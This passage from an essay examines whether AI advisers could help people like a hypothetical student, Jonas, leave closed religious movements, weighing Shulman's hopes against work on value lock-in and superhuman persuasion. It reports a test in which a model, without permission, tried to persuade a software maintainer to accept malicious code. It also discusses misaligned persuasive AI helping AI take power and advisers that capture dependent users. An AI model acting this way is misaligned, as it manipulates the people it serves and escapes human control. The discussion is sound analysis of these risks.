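Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run, that people often distrust reliable sources, and that a party could ask its adviser how to sabotage the government and win the next election. Shulman replied that some people already forecast politics better than others, so there is a skill for AI to improve on. He also thinks advisers could change policy without convincing everyone. Leaders would consult AIs that their own allies had built or audited, because good advice would help them stay in power. If 5% of voters switched parties because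 of honest advice, they could have an enormous effect. Those voters would also be harder for a saboteur to fool, because an adviser could help them work out who was to blame.

These replies are less convincing for movements. A 5% swing in an election can change the government for everyone, but if 5% of a movement's members take an adviser's advice and leave, the other 95% are still members.

### What it would take for Jonas to leave

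Suppose Jonas, the student who moved into a religious movement's house, gets access to one of these advisers. Shulman didn't discuss how someone would leave a closed group, so most of the steps below are inferences.

| Step | Basis | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas can consult a superhuman adviser for almost nothing | Shulman | The leaders take his phone or read his messages |
| He trusts it because rival groups' advisers agree with it | Shulman | He believes that all outsiders are deceived |
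| Someone whom believers respect vouches for it | Inference from Shulman's example of Grok | The leaders denounce that person |
| He asks about the movement's factual claims | Inference from Shulman's view that doctrines contain such claims | He never thinks of asking |
| It predicts how his life will go if he stays and if he leaves | Inference from Shulman's idea that voters could ask which party would leave them better off | He cares more about salvation than about happiness |
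| It helps him find a room, a job and his old friends | Inference from research on why members stay | He would still lose his friends in the house |
| Enough members do the same to weaken the leaders | Inference | The most committed members remain |

Shulman's historical examples support the step about factual claims. Opponents of letting women into various professions predicted harms that did not occur. A movement may similarly teach that people who leave it come to ruin, and an adviser could check this against what has happened to former members.

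He expects the method to reach beyond facts, so that no religious or political system "will come out unscathed". This is harder to accept, because we can check a rule of reasoning by whether it predicts elections, but no later event will show whether its conclusions about God are right. For hard questions, Shulman suggests testing whether an AI with only the knowledge of 1900 could foresee quantum mechanics. A believer could be impressed by an AI that passed and still deny that the same reasoning applies to revelation.

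Practical help might matter more to Jonas than argument. Barker and Galanter found that personal ties strongly influenced who joined the Unification Church. An adviser that found Jonas somewhere to live would remove one reason to stay. Debunking experiments have not tested this kind of help.

### Value lock-in

Shulman also worries that such technology could cause value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later argument cannot change it. He thinks few people would buy a service that openly lied to them. The Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, which means "truth". But people do like news that confirms their opinions, and he describes how a believer could come to choose propaganda without admitting it:

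1. I know by faith that my religion is true.
2. The supposedly honest AI weakens people's commitment to it.
3. I will therefore ask a different AI to manage what I read and whom I talk to, so that I stay faithful.

That AI might begin by getting the believer to think less about how it works. Shulman speculates that later technology could alter moods directly and make a person's devotion to a creed permanent.

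AI would also help small creeds overcome a shortage of expert defenders. Few scientists will defend the claim that God created the Earth several thousand years ago, so its supporters struggle to produce material that looks expert. With AI, any sect could have as many articulate and tireless defenders as it liked.

Governments could go further. Shulman imagines Iran's ruling clerics noticing that some AIs weaken faith and others strengthen it. They would have everyone, including themselves, use the AIs that strengthen it, and might then compete to appear the most devout. He points out that Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible. A party that used AI to maximise its officials' loyalty might never promote someone like him.

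Lock-in would be most dangerous if very few people controlled the strongest AI. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published under the pseudonym nonplus, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. The estimate is partly guesswork and assumes that superhuman AI arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Most of the risk involves a head of government.

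Shulman still expects AI to greatly improve public understanding and bring people largely into agreement on facts. He thinks the outcome will very likely be either much better or much worse than the situation today. His remedies for the bad outcome are limited. Companies can refuse to sell powerful models to governments such as North Korea's, but they can't stop those governments from using models that anyone can download.

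### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) develops the more worrying possibility. It draws heavily on Shulman's ideas, so the hopeful and worried cases partly come from the same person. Barnes described three kinds of persuasive AI and estimated how likely each was to become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She assumed that someone would spend about $100 million on developing it.

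| Kind of AI | What it achieves with about half of the people who use it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly persuasive AI | They know it may lie, but trust it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They trust its advice on things they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

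Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", but the assistant raises a serious problem for Shulman's proposal. It earns trust by being right about everyday matters that people can check, and its owner then exploits that trust on matters they can't. Shulman's adviser would also rely on a record of accuracy. How it differs from the assistant depends on whether outsiders can inspect the model and compare it with rivals.

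Barnes argues that movements already compete for people, and that those that spread aggressively and keep their members tend to grow. Their growth is slowed because children and converts learn a doctrine imperfectly, and because events eventually contradict false claims. Persuasive AI could weaken both limits. Parents who feared a rival's AI would let their children hear only their own side, and society might split into groups that could no longer reason with one another. In her middle scenario for 2031, 1% of people have given money to a cult that uses AI or regularly talk to an AI that promotes one.

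Like Mercier, she doubts that evolution left many easy ways to manipulate people. But she thinks persuaders have mostly lacked time with each person. Friends and spouses probably influence people far more than canvassers do, and an AI could spend as long with someone as a spouse does.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, made a more recent case in December. It has five parts.

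1. AI's ability to persuade is already well within the human range.
2. It could go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
3. Superhuman persuasion would help AI take power from humans in many of the likeliest scenarios.
4. It could be catastrophic even without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs or entrenching values that people would reject after better reflection.
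5. People should therefore do much more to prevent or counteract it.

Linch uses "superhuman persuasion" to mean being substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Muhammad at leading a religious movement, which would not require hypnosis or irresistible arguments. No experiment has come close to testing this. AI's victories over champion debaters and professional canvassers came in short text conversations. Linch also notes that sales and similar professions have not adopted AI unusually fast, which they probably would have done if it already did most of their work well. In a note added to the article, Linch says superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all AI research by itself.

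The evolutionary argument also supports a later date. According to *slightly super persuasion will do*, humans evolved to be far better at persuasion than at mathematics, so AI should surpass them at mathematics long before persuasion. But the paper adds that this is probably wrong, because language models already write persuasive legal arguments.

Tadepalli thinks persuasion is a rare case in which researchers can check whether success at a hard-to-grade task in experiments carries over to real life, and that so far it has not. If he is right, Shulman should worry too, because political and moral advice is also hard to grade, and an adviser could do very well in tests without being wise in practice.

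There is some evidence of harmful use. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites a report that extremist groups are using AI to expand their recruitment. It also describes a cybersecurity test in which a model, without permission, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute says such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

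### Persuasion that needs no lies

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that honesty would not remove these risks, which some discussions attribute to deceit. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really benefits both them and you, and show them the evidence. An AI that was superhumanly good at finding such actions would be superhumanly persuasive even if it never lied, and any skill at manipulation would make it more so.

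Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. Many senators disliked and distrusted him. But he learned what each of them wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, so that senators could exchange seats they didn't want for ones they did. He gained influence from every exchange. An AI could do the same for millions of people, and with each deal it would learn more about what they wanted. Everyone might gain from their own deal and still regret that the AI had become so powerful. Anyone who refused a deal would lose its full benefit and do almost nothing to stop other people's deals.

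A religious movement could recruit in the same way. Its AI might find a lonely student some friends, a cheap room and help with exams, say openly who was providing them, and ask only for an evening a week. A truth constraint wouldn't affect this offer. The offer isn't manipulation unless the movement hides something or pressures the student, but it could lead to indoctrination later, once leaving meant losing the room and the friends.

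An adviser could also make honest offers, such as work and housing for people who want to leave a movement. Binder considers whether a "guardian-angel AI" could compare offers on a person's behalf. He doubts that competition between AIs would stay even, because an AI that found better deals could use the proceeds to improve its position.

### Followers who refuse and leaders who forbid

Believers might have sensible reasons to refuse an adviser. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* describes a hypothetical world in which AI can produce a convincing argument for any conclusion. Taking arguments at face value would be a weakness in that world, and people without a trusted way to filter arguments might ignore clever ones altogether. Jonas's leaders could reasonably tell him that losing a debate with a superhuman AI proves nothing about his faith.

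Shulman would reply that agreement between AIs built by rival groups gives Jonas better evidence than the arguments themselves. Jonas can't judge whether an AI is fooling him, but he can see that AIs built by Muslims, atheists and Catholics agree on a date or a sum of money. This works only if he believes the AIs are independent. A leader could claim that Satan or a foreign government controls all of them, and would probably offer a loyal AI instead.

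A loyal AI would have a weakness, however, because members would also want it to fix computers and give medical advice, which requires sound reasoning. Shulman thinks it would need a "contorted epistemology" to explain why it reasons differently about sensitive topics, and members might notice. But some people found ordinary Chinese chatbots useful even though they wouldn't discuss Tiananmen, which suggests that many would tolerate the inconsistency.

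Leaders could also ban the adviser. In a free country, a ban is hard to enforce on members who go out to work or study, and it might make them curious. A government can do much more to enforce one by blocking foreign services and punishing people who use them. Shulman concedes that "there may be only so much you can do" about a regime determined to delude itself.

### An adviser that captures its users

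The more often an adviser is right, the less reason its users have to question it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting a persuasive AI would usually be in people's interest, though they wrongly picture it as a salesman they must resist. The danger is that they would not notice the few times something was wrong, or would have little incentive to investigate.

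This is a problem for anyone who uses an adviser to leave a movement. If Jonas lets the adviser choose his reading, friends and job, it will have a great deal of what Lifton called milieu control. It might use that control well, but a person who has just lost a community may be unusually dependent, and an adviser with a hidden purpose could replace one doctrine with another.

Shulman's safeguards are independent training, inspection of the model and cross-examination by other AIs. They reduce the danger only if the people running them are really independent. Jonas could protect himself a little by consulting more than one adviser and relying on friends for some of what he needs. The adviser could also give him information and contacts without managing his life.

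### Fanatics who reflect and do not change

The hopeful argument depends on people forming better beliefs as they learn more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, once proposed that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more and were closer to the people they wish to be. Such an AI might free a casual follower from a movement, but a committed fanatic may wish to be more devout and less open to doubt. If they think God has revealed the whole truth, they will see a change of mind as a failure of faith, however much evidence supports it.

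Honesty might also conflict with kindness. For example, the elderly ruler of a religious state might have ordered thousands of executions. An adviser could not persuade him that his beliefs are false without showing him that he had killed those people for nothing. An AI that put his peace of mind first might keep him from finding out.

Such people are probably a minority in most movements. Many followers join for company, go along with the group or hope to get ahead. Most people who joined the Unification Church left within two years, and even people who called a conspiracy theory extremely important to them became somewhat less sure of it after talking to an AI. Nobody can know what a fanatic would conclude after years of honest reflection, since few have tried it. But the most committed members often lead the movement and may decide whether anyone else gets to reflect. An adviser that could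 not change these leaders' minds might still help others leave or limit the harm the leaders do.

### Religious freedom and autonomy

An adviser might also wrong people by persuading them. Persuasion respects people's autonomy because they can examine the reasons and reject them. If an AI could out-argue Jonas on either side of any question, he would lose the argument even if he was right. One test of the adviser is whether the same AI could have made him more devout if told to defend the movement. If it could, his new belief depended on who gave the AI its instructions. And if he gave in because the adviser is usually right, he replaced the movement's authority with the adviser's.

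But keeping evidence from Jonas would not respect his autonomy either, particularly when the movement already restricts what he hears. Teachers change the minds of students who can't match them in argument, and few people object if the teachers are honest and allow disagreement. Shulman's proposal doesn't require an adviser to convert anyone. An adviser could meet the same standard as those teachers by waiting until Jonas asked, giving the best case for and against his faith, admitting where evidence is lacking, and leaving him time to think.

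It also matters who sends the adviser. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated the religious freedom of a Jehovah's Witness by convicting him of proselytism. The court distinguished ordinary religious witness from improper methods, such as putting pressure on people in distress. By that standard, a former member should be free to offer Jonas a critical adviser. A state that made believers talk to one would repeat the deprogrammers' mistake of using force. It would also intrude on people whose religion consists mainly of prayer, ritual and community, and who never asked to have it examined.

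### Whether attack or defence gains more

If everyone's AI improves, propagandists and the public's defenders will both have better tools. Barnes thinks which side benefits could depend on whether people adopt truthful assistants before highly persuasive AI spreads. If they do, the assistants can filter out manipulation. If they don't, she expects a "point of no return" after which the owners of persuasive AI can take over any effort to certify which AIs are truthful.

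Nobody seems to have tested two AIs that compete for the same person's beliefs over months. The closest evidence comes from the first experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, in which an AI raised belief by 13.6 points and a second AI's correction then lowered it by about 18. In that study everyone received the correction. Outside it, the result would depend on how many people the correction reached:

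average change = effect of the false case − (share who hear the correction × effect of the correction)

With these figures, belief ends up lower than it began only if the correction reaches more than about 76% of the people who heard the false case. If it reaches 20%, belief rises by 10 points. If better AI doubled both effects, the threshold would still be about 76%, but belief would rise by 20 points when the correction reached 20%. Equal progress therefore helps whichever side already has enough reach to come out ahead. The calculation is crude because the researchers made their corrections under ideal conditions, and progress may also be unequal.

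| | Defence gains more if | Attack gains more if |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | People adopt honest assistants early | Persuasive AI spreads first |
| Control | People choose among independent assistants | A leader or government chooses for them |
| Subject | Evidence can settle the claim | The doctrine is untestable or few facts exist |
| Visibility | The defender can see what the attacker tells people | The attacker works in private |
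| Ability | A trusted AI can check the attacker's arguments | The attacker's AI is too far ahead |
| Method | The attacker relies on lies | The attacker offers real benefits |

A closed movement meets most of the conditions in the right-hand column, while many people in open societies still have a choice of assistants. Defenders in open societies can try to act before persuasive AI becomes much stronger. Barnes wanted AI companies to avoid training models on simple customer approval, and wanted outside groups to certify truthful models. Shulman favours independent watchdogs that regularly test the big companies' models for honesty. These watchdogs would have far less money than the companies, but the public would have more reason to believe them.
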